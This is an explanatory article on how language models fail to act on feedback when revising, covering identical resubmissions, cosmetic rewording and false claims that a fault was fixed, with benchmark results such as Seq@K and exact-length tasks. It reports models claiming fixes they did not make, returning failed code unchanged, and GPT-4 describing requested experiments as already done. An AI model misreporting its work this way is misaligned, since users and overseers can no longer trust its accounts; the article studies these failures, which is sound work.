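# When Language Models Revise Without Fixing: Unchanged Outputs, Cosmetic Edits and False Claims of a Fix

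## Three ways a revision can fail to fix anything, and how each is checked

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes by continuing the text it receives. People use these models for reports, translations, computer code and much else, and a good part of that work is revision, in which someone points out a mistake and the model rewrites its text. The revision can fail in three ways. The new version may be identical to the old one. It may be worded differently but still contain the mistake. The accompanying message may also report a correction that is not in the text. Researchers have measured all three failures, but with very different methods, so interpreting their results requires knowing what each method can detect.

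### The revision loop

The studies all use some version of the same loop. The model is given a task, such as summarising a clinical trial, and writes a draft. A critique (more commonly called "feedback") then describes what is wrong with the draft, and the model produces a revision, usually with a short message such as "Fixed, thanks for catching that." The revision can then serve as the draft for another round. The definitions below assume that the critique is correct, so a model that leaves the text unchanged has failed.

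Critiques can come from a person, a second model or a program. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) sorts feedback into four kinds: none, the result of running the model's code, comments from a critic model, and a bare right-or-wrong verdict from a verifier, a program that uses fixed rules to check whether an output meets a requirement.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. That computation takes in the whole context: the task, the draft, the critique, and whatever part of the revision the model has already produced. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, put the loop into one line:

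*y*ₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | *x*, *y*ₜ, *v*ₜ, *h*ₜ )

Here *x* is the task, *y*ₜ is the draft after *t* revisions, *v*ₜ is the critique, *h*ₜ is whatever earlier drafts and critiques remain in the context, and π is the model's probability distribution over possible texts. The revision *y*ₜ₊₁ is one draw from π. The formula does not require *y*ₜ₊₁ to differ from *y*ₜ. A chat model usually rewrites the whole text while the faulty sentence is still in its context.

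Some experiments measure the probabilities a model assigns to tokens. The probability of a long text is a product of many small numbers, so researchers add their logarithms instead. A token with probability 0.8 has a log-probability of about −0.22, and one with probability 0.1 has about −2.30, so values closer to zero mean a more probable token. If a draft contains a wrong figure, researchers can compare the log-probabilities of the wrong and right figures, first with the draft in the context and then without it. The change in the gap between them measures how much the draft shifts the model towards repeating the error.

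Training can change these probabilities. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as flawed drafts paired with good revisions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward can be based on human ratings, as in the outline that CS 61A, an introductory computing course, gives its students. It can also come from a program that compares each answer with the known solution. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used this second kind of reward in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* to train models to correct their own mathematics and code.

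An agent is a model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files or look things up. The fix an agent claims to have made is often to a file or a database, so a reader can't tell from the reply alone whether the claim is true.

### Three questions about a revision

The three failures are easiest to define by asking whether the text changed, whether the flagged fault is gone, and what the reply says about the fault. These questions can have different answers.

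An **unchanged output** is a revision identical, or nearly identical, to the draft. A **cosmetic edit** changes wording or layout but leaves the flagged fault in place. A **false claim of a fix** is a statement that the fault has been corrected when the text, code or system state shows it has not. The first two terms describe the text, while the third describes a mismatch between the text and the message that accompanies it, so a false claim can occur with either of the other failures or with neither.

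With three yes-or-no questions there are eight conceivable combinations. Two drop out, because an identical text cannot have lost its fault.

| Did the text change? | Is the fault gone? | Does the reply claim a fix? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Unchanged output |
| No | No | Yes | Unchanged output with a false claim |
| Yes | No | No | Cosmetic edit or failed repair |
| Yes | No | Yes | Cosmetic edit or failed repair, with a false claim |
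| Yes | Yes | No | Fix that the reply does not mention |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fix that the reply reports correctly |

*Flash glitching fixed it thinks it fixed*, an undated post by Techniq42 on a Google developer forum, illustrates the second row. Techniq42 reports asking Google's Gemini models to correct a problem. The models appeared to work on it, then returned the same output and said it was fixed. When asked to check its work, the model apologised and did the same thing again. The thread ends with a reply asking for the prompt so as to reproduce the problem. This is an anecdote, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

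"Failed repair" in the table covers edits that change the faulty content but leave it wrong, which "cosmetic" does not describe. For example, a model might change 15% to 13% when the correct figure is 12%. If the model then reports "corrected to 12%", the report is false even though the model made a real edit. Evidence that a model changed the faulty content therefore does not show that its report of the change is accurate.

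### One sentence, revised three ways

Take this draft, from a summary of a clinical trial:

> The trial enrolled 240 patients and cut relapses by 15%.

The critique says that the figure is 12%. Three possible revisions follow, with the number of words that differ from the draft.

| Revision | Words changed | Edit-distance ratio | Correct figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 240 patients and cut relapses by 15%. | 0 | 0 | No |
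| The study recruited 240 patients and reduced relapses by 15%. | 3 | 0.15 | No |
| The trial enrolled 240 patients and cut relapses by 12%. | 1 | 0.05 | Yes |

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Long texts offer more to edit than short ones, so researchers usually divide the distance by some measure of length. Kumar and colleagues divide by the total length of both responses, and the table uses the same method. Each sentence has ten words, so the total is twenty and the ratios are 0/20, 3/20 and 1/20.

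The only revision that fixes anything has a third of the cosmetic edit's ratio. A researcher who treated every ratio below 0.1 as "no real revision" would discard the fix along with the unchanged copy and count only the cosmetic edit as a serious attempt. The example was chosen to make this point, but many real faults are just as small, such as a wrong number, a missing "not" or a reversed comparison sign.

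The ratio also depends on how it is calculated, which a reader has to look up. Dividing by the length of the draft alone would double the two non-zero values, to 0.30 and 0.10. Counting characters instead of words would make the correction a single substitution, 5 to 2, and widen the gap. Replacing all ten words of a draft with ten others scores only 0.5 when the divisor is the combined length, since at most ten substitutions are divided by twenty words. A ratio of 0.4 may therefore be a light revision or a nearly total one, depending on the formula.

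Cruder measures of change miss even more. Jiang and colleagues, who partly study whether models can hit an exact word count, use "zero action" for a revision that leaves the number of words the same, though they note that the text may still have changed. All three revisions above have ten words, so all three would count as zero action.

Exact comparison is the obvious way to find copies because it is easy to run and requires no judgment. The same paper uses it to detect recurrence, its term for an unsuccessful output that matches an earlier draft byte for byte. Exact comparison misses a copy that differs by even one stray space. A researcher can catch such near-copies by allowing a one-character difference, but this would also count the correct change from 15 to 12 as "unchanged". Researchers therefore need to check whether a near-copy still contains the fault before counting it as a failure.

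Researchers studying human writers met the same difficulty decades ago. In 1981, Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte proposed separating surface changes, such as spelling, punctuation and paraphrase, which neither add nor remove information, from text-base changes, which do. They divided text-base changes further by whether they would alter a summary of the text. Guislain (1988) reviews their scheme in *Revision*. Faigley and Witte compared six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults. The inexperienced writers made mostly surface changes, and the experts made fewer revisions than the advanced students. Guislain also describes Lillian Bridwell's study of a hundred twelfth-graders, in which the most heavily revised essays received ratings from the top of the scale to the bottom. These are small studies of people, so they are no guide to how models behave, but in both,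 the amount of revision was a poor measure of its quality.

The rewording of the trial sentence is a surface change in Faigley and Witte's sense, and the new figure is a text-base change. Their taxonomy classifies edits by their effect on meaning, and addressing a critique can require either kind, so a surface change is not necessarily cosmetic. If the critique had been that "relapses" was misspelt, correcting the spelling would be a surface change and a complete fix. If a model responded to the complaint about the 15% by adding a sentence on side effects, that would be a text-base change, but it would not fix the problem.

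### Checking the fault itself

A target check tests whether the specific flagged fault is gone, whatever else changed. For the trial sentence, it tests whether the text now gives the reduction as 12%. A program can do this well when the requirement is mechanical. Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose such requirements: an exact number of words, certain words in certain positions, and sentences within a length limit. Their verifier lists every remaining violation after each round, and the same fixed rules write the critique and decide success, so a model's failure can't be blamed on a vague or mistaken critique. However, these tasks are narrow and very different from repairing an argument.

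Checking revisions of open-ended writing requires reading them. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how models improve over several attempts with feedback after each failure. The team could use a program to find identical code that had been resubmitted, but had to inspect revisions manually to find those that changed the text without addressing the feedback. Because they could not inspect every revision, they used 14 examples found by hand to write instructions for a model, Claude Opus 5.5, which then judged 842 revisions request by request. They count a revision as unhelpful if it satisfies none of the outstanding requests. This category includes failed repairs as well as cosmetic edits, so its size is an upper bound on the number of cosmetic edits among those revisions.

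How reliably a model can judge a revision depends heavily on the question it is asked. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tried two questions on the same judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, using good answers in which they had planted errors. When they described the correct repair and asked whether the revision had made it, the judge's verdicts matched those of human annotators well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They also showed the judge two revisions side by side and asked which was better. In the 205 cases they examined where only one revision had removed the error, the judge picked that revision just 54.6% of the time, and otherwise picked the faulty one or called a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards stylistic improvements, which can lead the judge to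 rate a cosmetic edit above a real fix.

I would not read that as a licence to trust every judge that gets the narrower question, and the same paper supplies the reason.

Agreement between the judge and the annotators fell to a kappa of 0.24 on complaints from real conversations, where nobody had planted the error and some users never stated the right answer.

A target check is also designed to test only whether the targeted error was fixed. A revision that changes 15% to 12% but also wrongly changes 240 patients to 204 would pass. Yen and colleagues found that revisions meeting every point of the feedback could still fail the task because they broke a requirement that the earlier attempt had met. This failure is different from the ones defined above, and a study needs a separate check to catch it.

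The model's message about its revision also needs to be checked. When the fault is in visible text, this takes little more than the target check. If the reply says the figure is now 12%, a reader can see whether the sentence says 12%. But replies often claim more than that. "I checked the figure against the trial report and corrected it" makes two claims, and the corrected sentence supports only the second. The model may have opened the report, or it may have copied the number from the critique. Only a record of its actions, such as a log of the files it opened and the commands it ran, can show which it did. The same is true when an agent reports passing tests, because the code may be correct even if the agent never ran them.

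### What the critique added

If a model revises a draft after receiving a critique and the fault disappears, the critique may not be the reason. Asking a model to improve a text can remove errors that nobody mentioned, and a second attempt can succeed by luck. A no-feedback control measures the critique's contribution by having the model revise the same draft without the critique and comparing the two results.

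Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran this comparison on 2,000 answers with planted errors. Some errors swapped cause and effect, while others replaced a name or number, reversed a logical condition or dropped a crucial detail. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts is missing its condition and deletes every account. Gemini 3 Flash, the larger of their two revising models, removed 95.6% of the errors when it had a critique explaining the repair. It removed 86.3% without any critique, so the critique added about nine points.

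The critique mattered far more for the smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The paper reports the rise inconsistently, as 42.7% to 77.9% in the text and 49.2% to 80.8% in a table, but the gain exceeds 30 points either way. The team also tried weaker critiques on a subset of the answers. When the critique pointed out the problem without the remedy, which for the trial sentence would be "the relapse figure is wrong" rather than "the figure is 12%", the larger model fixed 92.8% of cases. When the critique said only that a problem existed, as in "there is a mistake", the larger model fixed 89.7%.

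How much the control can achieve depends on what other information the model has. If the trial report is in the context, a model might notice the mismatch unprompted. Without the report, the sentence contains no clue about the 15% figure, and the critique is the only source of the right number.

A related comparison has the model start again without its earlier answer or any feedback. Yen and colleagues did this on a set of knowledge-heavy tasks, each graded against a list of requirements, and measured the share of initially failed requirements that a later attempt met. Fresh attempts met 36.5% of them. Revisions met 34.4% when the model was told only that it had failed, 36.8% when it received a critique from a model that had not seen the requirements, and 73.8% when the critique came from a model that had seen them. The critique written without the requirements therefore appears to have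 added almost nothing, which the 36.8% figure alone would not show. This comparison is looser than a true no-feedback control because a fresh attempt lacks the old draft as well as the critique, and the draft may itself help or hinder.

Automatic post-editing, in which a system tries to correct a machine translation, has a still simpler check. *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019) explains that the organisers of the yearly competition at WMT, the main machine-translation conference, compare every entry with a "do-nothing" system that returns each translation untouched. The main score is TER, which counts the edits still needed to reach a human-corrected version, so lower is better. *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Negri and colleagues, 2018) reported improvements of up to 6.24 points over doing nothing where the original translations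 were poor. *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Negri and Turchi, 2023) reported that no official entry beat the untouched text, which was already of a high standard that year.

Those systems had no critique to act on, and some of the translations needed no correction, so leaving the text unchanged was sometimes right. It is never right after a valid critique, and a system that changes nothing scores zero on a target check by definition. That system can still score respectably on general quality, because an unchanged draft keeps its strengths. A study that reports only overall quality can therefore make a model that ignores its critiques look competent.

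Controls can reveal harm too. *Beyond QASecClaw*, a study of software checking, had a model decide whether programs satisfied a stated property.

In *Beyond QASecClaw* (2026), a model working on 32 tasks without feedback averaged 12.7 correct verdicts, 1 wrong and 18.3 unresolved. When it was given the raw output of a checking program, correct verdicts rose to 22.0 and wrong ones to 7. The researchers did not give the model the further test they used to filter out the checker's false alarms, so the result does not show that it would have ignored better evidence.

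## How often models return the draft unchanged

The share of revisions that exactly repeat an earlier draft ranges from zero to about 70%, depending on the model and the task. Most of the figures come from two benchmarks published in September and October 2026. Both save every draft, compare the drafts character by character, and use tasks where a program can confirm that the returned draft is still wrong. The tasks are short Python functions in one benchmark and texts of up to 500 words in the other.

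### Resubmitted code

Yen and colleagues use Seq@K, also the name of their paper, to mean the share of tasks that a model solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after each failure. The attempts stop at the first success. With K set to five, as in most of their runs, a model makes at most four revisions per task. Before each revision, the model receives the task again, along with every earlier attempt, the feedback on it, and an instruction to review them and provide an improved answer. The more common measure, Pass@K, also allows K attempts, but the model makes each one from the original prompt alone.

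The coding tasks come from two existing collections, 45 from MBPP Pro and 40 from HumanEval Pro. Each task requires a simple Python function and a harder one that builds on it, and hidden tests check whether the code works. The most informative feedback shows the model at most two of the tests its code failed, including how each test called the function, what the right result was and what the code returned instead.

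Yen and colleagues ran four models six times each and counted how often a revision exactly matched the previous attempt. The table shows those rates alongside the share of tasks each model solved in five attempts, both without feedback and with the failed tests.

| Model | Identical revisions | MBPP Pro, no feedback | MBPP Pro, failed tests shown | HumanEval Pro, no feedback | HumanEval Pro, failed tests shown |
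|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 48% | 45.2% | 67.4% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6% | 59.3% | 77.0% | 34.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 52.6% | 97.8% | 25.0% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 63.7% | 98.5% | 35.8% | 97.5% |

The HumanEval Pro results suggest that the model that copies most, Qwen3 Coder Flash, isn't simply the worst programmer of the four. Without feedback, it solved more of those tasks than Gemini 3 Flash, but with feedback Gemini solved almost twice as many as Qwen. Copying doesn't account for the whole gap, though, since DeepSeek V3.2 rarely resubmitted its code and still finished far behind Gemini and Sonnet.

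The 48% is a share of revisions, not of tasks. Suppose a model fails two tasks, fixes one on its next attempt, and resubmits the same code four times on the other. It got stuck on half of the tasks, but 80% of its revisions are copies. Any benchmark that stops at the first success gives this extra weight to tasks where the model is stuck.

One of the paper's worked examples shows what a copy looks like in practice. The task asks for a function that detects a negative running balance in one bank account, and another that extends the check to several accounts. By mistake, the task never mentions the name that the tests use for the second function, `any_account_below_zero`. The feedback does. Qwen3 Coder Flash had called its function `below_zero`, and it submitted the same code again on attempts 2 and 3. On attempt 4 it wrote that the task seemed to contain a copy-paste error, kept the old name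 anyway, and introduced an indentation error. Attempt 5 was identical to attempt 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same feedback, renamed its function and passed on its second attempt. (Yen and colleagues left this task and 14 others with similar defects out of the success rates above.)

Comparing each attempt only with the one before it would catch the copies on attempts 2 and 3 but miss attempt 5, which returns to the original code after a different attempt 4. The 48% may therefore understate how often the model returned to code that had already failed.

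### Repeated drafts when the feedback is complete

Jiang and colleagues count such returns and call them recurrences. They gave 19 models 480 tasks in each of three families and allowed up to eight revisions per task, which makes 27,360 series of revisions. If a text has the wrong length, the verifier's message includes the current word count, the target, the number of words to add or delete, and any required phrases that are missing. Each lexical and compositional task comes with a human-written answer that passes the same checks, so its requirements can be met.

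Average success rates across the three families ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ("1.7B" means 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts.) Most of the series that failed involved repetition.

| | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the text must do | Hit an exact word count and keep certain phrases | Contain certain words, some in set positions or at the ends of sentences | Have a set number of sentences, with forbidden words or limits on sentence length |
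| Failed series | 5,272 | 4,805 | 2,093 |
| Failed series with a recurrence | 84.8% | 78.7% | 90.2% |
| Failed series ending in three identical drafts | 55.4% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
| Failed series ending in a repeating cycle | 13.6% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Series that failed with a recurrence, as a share of all series | 49.0% | 41.5% | 20.7% |

A "repeating cycle" here means that a model alternated between two, three or four drafts, for instance A, B, A, B.

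The percentages of failed series leave out the series that succeeded, which affects how the tasks rank. The compositional tasks have the highest rate of recurrence among failures, at 90.2%, but models failed those tasks least often, so they have the lowest rate among all series, at 20.7%. The failures also come mostly from the weaker models. The 12 smaller models that Jiang and colleagues ran on their own machines produced 4,622 of the 5,272 exact-length failures, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed only 3 of its 1,440 series and Claude Opus 5 failed 15. If two of GPT-5.6 Sol's three failures contained a repeated draft, a chart of failures would show a rate of 67%, but three series are too few to reveal much about the model.

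For the strongest models, the better measure is the share of all revisions that repeat an earlier draft, including revisions in series that eventually succeed. Jiang and colleagues report this share for the first four revisions of the exact-length tasks. The table shows some of the 19 models.

| Model | Revisions that repeat an earlier draft | First draft correct | Correct within eight revisions |
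|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.9% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.1% | 2.3% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 43.6% | 0.8% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.9% | 3.8% | 68.5% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 6.8% | 1.0% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% | 3.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% | 7.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 5.2% | 99.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never got the length right on its first draft. It got the length right 32.4% of the time after one revision, 84.3% after three and 99.6% after eight, so its low rate of repetition was measured on a task where it had to revise. The compositional tasks are a much weaker test of whether it repeats a draft that needs revising, since 96.5% of its first drafts there were already correct.

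A low rate of copying is weak evidence that a model is acting on its feedback. Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 3.3 8B both rarely repeated an earlier draft, but Llama solved most of the tasks while Granite solved very few, because its new texts kept missing the target. A higher rate of copying doesn't rule out success either, since GLM-5.2 repeated an earlier draft in a quarter of its early revisions and still solved 68.5% of the tasks.

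More rounds did not help much. Jiang and colleagues selected 144 of the series that had failed after eight revisions and let them continue to 32 revisions. Twelve succeeded, 113 kept failing, and 19 reached the model's context limit. Ten of the twelve successes came from Llama 3.1 8B. Because this was a selected sample, the proportions do not apply to failed series in general.

### Requested changes and actual changes

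A copy is the extreme case of changing too little. To study less extreme cases, Jiang and colleagues kept a draft fixed and varied only the target length, so that the verifier asked for 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 more or fewer words. They then plotted the median change the model made against the requested change, and they call the result a response curve. A model that always makes the requested change produces a diagonal line. Where the curve is flat at zero, the typical revision has exactly as many words as the draft.

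They drew curves for ten models from 24 texts and checked them on 48 others. The patterns were similar in both sets, with a rank correlation above 0.85 for every model.

Qwen3 30B-A3B had the flattest curve. Its median change in length was zero for every tested request, from deleting 10 words to adding 20, in both sets of texts. On the 48 texts, 59.5% of its revisions kept the word count the same and 35.0% changed it in the requested direction. The wording may still have changed when the word count did not, but in the ordinary series of exact-length revisions, 65.7% of this model's early revisions repeated an earlier draft exactly, so many of the same-length revisions here were probably copies too.

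This may come from the way developers train models to follow instructions. The experiment included two models, each before that training (the "base" version) and after it, and the results differ.

| On the 48 texts | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | Qwen3 8B, base | Qwen3 8B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count unchanged | 46.2% | 5.8% | 35.9% | 49.8% |
| Changed in the right direction | 30.7% | 90.1% | 39.1% | 47.4% |
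| Ended further from the target | 51.2% | 21.1% | 47.3% | 14.2% |

(The rows overlap, because an edit can go in the right direction and overshoot so far that the text ends up further from the target.)

The tuned Llama model nearly always edits, and usually in the right direction. The tuned Qwen model does much less damage than its base version, but it also leaves the length unchanged more often. The developers trained the two models on different data and by different methods, so the comparison can't show which part of the training made the difference. It does rule out the claim that instruction tuning always makes models more likely to change a draft, or always less likely.

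Among the Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones did not come consistently closer to the diagonal either. Qwen3 32B tended to delete too many words and add too few. Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, followed the diagonal fairly closely when both adding and deleting words, but solved only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks, which require the exact word count and every specified phrase.

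Jiang and colleagues also used the curves to predict how nine of the models would edit in ordinary series of revisions. A model's own curve missed the actual change in word count by 15.54 words on average, against 17.45 for a single curve shared by all the models. So the models do have distinct habits, but accounting for them improves the predictions only modestly. For six of the nine models, predicting no change in word count was more accurate than using the model's own curve. Copying explains only part of this. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B is one of the six, and it edits nearly every time, but its changes in those series averaged just eight words, so a prediction of zero was usually close.

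### Repetition and later success

Jiang and colleagues found that models were less likely to recover once they had started repeating themselves. They took the 6,274 exact-length series that were still unsolved after four revisions and looked at which ones succeeded in the next four. For each series, they used the fraction of drafts so far that repeated an earlier one. They estimated that the odds of success with a fraction of one were 0.047 times the odds with a fraction of zero (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.130).

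Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a series with an even chance of success has odds of 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.047 lowers the probability of success from 50% to about 4.5%. The 0.047 figure compares the two ends of the scale, so the difference would be smaller for a series with one or two repeats.

The estimate is "adjusted", meaning that the statistical model also accounts for other differences between the series. These include how far the current draft is from the target, how many phrases are missing, how much progress the model has already made, which model it is, and where the text came from. Without this adjustment, the ratio might only show that weak models repeat more and succeed less.

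Even so, the result is an association. Some texts are probably harder for a given model in ways these measurements miss, and that difficulty could cause both the repetition and the later failure. If so, forcing the model to write something different would stop the repetition without leading to success. Jiang and colleagues describe the link as predictive and do not claim that repetition causes failure. Their intervention supports that caution, because deleting the earlier dialogue changed how often models escaped from repetition far more than how often they finally succeeded.

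The association also provides little evidence about the best models, because few of their series contained any repetition. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each had only three such series in this analysis, and Gemini 3.6 Flash had one. For Qwen3 1.7B, 470 of the 474 unsolved series contained a repeat, which left only four without one for comparison. Repetition also seems to add little to model rankings. Jiang and colleagues had planned to rank models by a ratio of early success to early repetition, but found that early success alone did at least as well.

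### Longer texts and newer models

The counts of exact copies leave out near-copies and rewordings. The fourth attempt in the bank-account example would be counted as a new draft, although it kept the wrong function name. So the rates above are lower limits on how often a revision failed to fix the fault.

How much exact-match counts miss depends on the length of the text and on how the program picks each token. Jiang and colleagues ran their 12 local models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. A model that slightly favours the old wording at every step will then reproduce the entire draft. In their main runs, Yen and colleagues instead drew tokens at random according to adjusted probabilities, so even a strongly favoured token may not be chosen. Suppose a draft has 300 tokens and the model has a 99.9% chance of repeating each one. The chance of an exact copy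 is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. With a 99% chance per token, it is only about 5%, though about 297 of the 300 tokens would typically match if the model continued with the old text after each change. A long report could therefore come back almost unchanged repeatedly without an exact match.

This is one reason to be careful about applying these percentages to open-ended prose. Another is that the faults differ. To change a word count by three, a model can edit almost any sentence. Answering a critique of an argument may require new facts or a new structure, and a model can easily produce something that only looks like an answer. I expect exact copies to be rarer in such work and ineffective rewording to be more common, though neither benchmark tests this.

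A chat model has to write the old text out again to return it unchanged, but a coding agent edits files in place and can leave them unchanged by doing nothing. Leaving files unchanged can also be reasonable for a turn. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 coding agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on fixing bugs in conversation with a simulated user. Its software compares the agent's files before and after each turn, and the scoring counts a turn without an edit as half a turn because an agent may use it to ask a question or discuss the problem. A count of unchanged turns would therefore include both turns where the agent asked a useful question and turns where it ignored a critique.

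*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) provides the closest thing to a count for newer models. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each wrote complete data science projects, with code and a paper of typically about 3,600 words. A grading model scored each project on 26 items and commented on each item. The writing model then received the scores, the comments and a report on which scripts had run, and had two chances to revise. In 35 of the 294 revision rounds (12%), the writing model changed no files.

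The 12% is not a failure rate, because a writer whose draft got full marks had nothing to fix, and some graders were very generous. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave full marks to 51% of the projects it graded, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41%. The figure also pools all seven models, so it doesn't show the rate for Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol alone.

Alexander's count of individual items avoids the problem of full marks. Graders took points off 3,564 items. The writer changed a file related to the item in 76% of those cases and left every related file unchanged in the other 24%, about 855 items. Some of the graders' comments on those items may have been mistaken, since they came from models, and some writers ran out of time or tool calls. A changed file is also weak evidence that the writer responded to a comment, because the whole paper is a single file. One edited sentence in the introduction would count as a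 change for the items on the results, the discussion and the prose as well. Among the items with a changed file, the score rose in only 47% of cases.

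## Revisions that reword the text and leave the fault

A program that looks for identical drafts counts a reworded draft as new even if the fault remains. To catch a cosmetic edit, someone has to check for the particular fault. Two conversations that Yen and colleagues recorded show how easily a fluent rewrite can leave the fault in place.

In the first, GPT-5.2 plays an adviser on side hustles who has been told to decline questions on other subjects. A user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The model answers, and the feedback is that it should have declined. In every revision the model still argues that AI does not make painting irrelevant, and changes only the side hustle it recommends: live event painting, then pet portraits, then painting commissions. All five attempts fail the same requirement. Another model could act on this kind of feedback: Gemini 3 Flash received it on the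 same task, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

In the second conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro plays a strength-training coach for women aged 18 to 70. A 20-year-old who plays on a men's netball team asks for a chest training plan. The model correctly refuses in every attempt, but the rubric (the list of requirements used for grading) requires the refusal to be explicitly based on the user's gender. Each revision rewords the refusal but again gives the netball team as the reason, so this conversation also fails five times.

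The coaching case is a less clear failure than the painting case. The critic, GPT-5.2, had the rubric but wrote its feedback as probing questions, so DeepSeek may have had to infer which reason was missing.

Measuring how much the text changed would not have caught either case. In *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding*, DeVilling (2025) had three small models review and improve their own answers for ten rounds without any critique. The average edit-distance ratio between successive versions fell from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in the late ones, so the models were still rewriting at the end. But on tasks with a right answer, wrong answers often remained, in tidier wording. DeVilling gives no rate for this, and the models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) are now old.

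### How often a revision meets none of the feedback

Yen and colleagues' 842 labelled revisions give the broadest count.

| What the revision did | Revisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met none of the outstanding requests | 186 | 22% |
| Met at least one request, fully or partly, but not all in full | 289 | 34% |
| Met every request in full | 367 | 44% |

Claude Opus 5.5 assigned these labels using instructions that Yen and colleagues had written. For each revision, it listed the changes that the feedback requested, set aside any it judged invalid, and decided whether the revision made each of the others. It had to quote the revised text as evidence. It did not see which model had written the revision or whether the grader had passed it.

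Claude Sonnet independently labelled 165 revisions and agreed with Opus 5.5 on the category for 80% of them (kappa 0.73). Agreement was weaker on the knowledge-heavy tasks, such as the strength coach (kappa 0.53). No person labelled the full set, and three of the tested models were Claude models, like both labellers. The 22% figure is therefore based on one model's judgments, which were fairly repeatable.

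The figure is also not a rate of cosmetic edits, because it includes failed repairs and identical resubmissions. About a third of the revisions that Opus 5.5 labelled were code, before Yen and colleagues dropped some with defective tasks or invalid feedback. One of the four coding models was Qwen3 Coder Flash, which often resubmitted its work unchanged. But cosmetic edits can also fall into the middle category. If the feedback lists four problems and the model fixes one and rewords the passages containing the other three, the revision counts as having met some of the feedback.

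Revisions that met none of the requests almost never passed the next grading. Many that met every request also failed, because they broke something that had been right. In one conversation, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements. The number it failed fell from four to one over five attempts. On the last attempt it fixed the only remaining fault, which concerned generalisations about a group of people, but failed a different requirement because it rewrote material it should have left for a person to handle. The final verdict was the same as in the painting conversation, although this model had been acting on the grader's feedback.

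### Critiques that do not name the fault

A model can follow a critique completely and still leave the fault in place if the critique is about something else. Suppose a report fails because it does not name its data source, but the critic complains about its tone. If the model improves the tone, it has done what the critic wanted, and the report still fails. Anyone comparing the two drafts would see that only the wording had improved, and could easily blame the model.

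The earlier comparison of critics shows how much having the rubric matters. Yen and colleagues also report the share of failed requirements that each model fixed in its best later attempt, across 30 tasks.

| Model | Fresh attempts | Critic without the rubric | Critic with the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.2% | 26.0% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.1% | 44.0% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 42.0% | 69.8% |
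| GPT-5.2 | 39.4% | 37.4% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 37.9% | 30.7% | 72.2% |

On average, models did about as well with the uninformed critic as with fresh attempts, but Gemini 3 Flash did 11 points better with the critic and Opus 4.7 did 11 points worse. With so few tasks, some of that spread may be due to chance. The gain from the informed critic was far larger and appeared for every model.

However, uninformed critics do not explain the 22%. In every run that Opus 5.5 labelled, the feedback was failed tests, the grader's own verdicts, or comments from a critic that had seen the rubric. Opus 5.5 also checked each revision against the requests in that feedback, not against the hidden requirements. So in those 186 revisions, the model failed to do something it had been asked to do, though the request was sometimes phrased only as a question.

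### Surface edits in scientific prose

Peer review is useful for studying revision because the critique and the authors' edits are often both available. For *ARIES*, D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues (2023) collected reviewers' comments on computer science papers and the edits the authors made in response. They gave GPT-4 the same comments and papers, and two of the researchers compared its edits with the authors' for 85 comments.

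| | GPT-4's edits | Authors' edits |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the wording of the comment | 48% | 4% |
| Promise something for later, or point to material elsewhere | 21% | 6% |
| Contain specific technical details | 38% | 53% |
| Do directly what the reviewer asked | 94% | 68% |

The last row shows why such edits look good. GPT-4 almost never disagreed with a reviewer or answered the concern indirectly, as authors often did, so a check on whether the edit responds to the comment would favour GPT-4. When one reviewer wanted tests on noisy and blurred input, GPT-4 restated the request as though the tests had been done, adding a sentence saying that the authors "also investigate their performance with respect to more natural perturbations".

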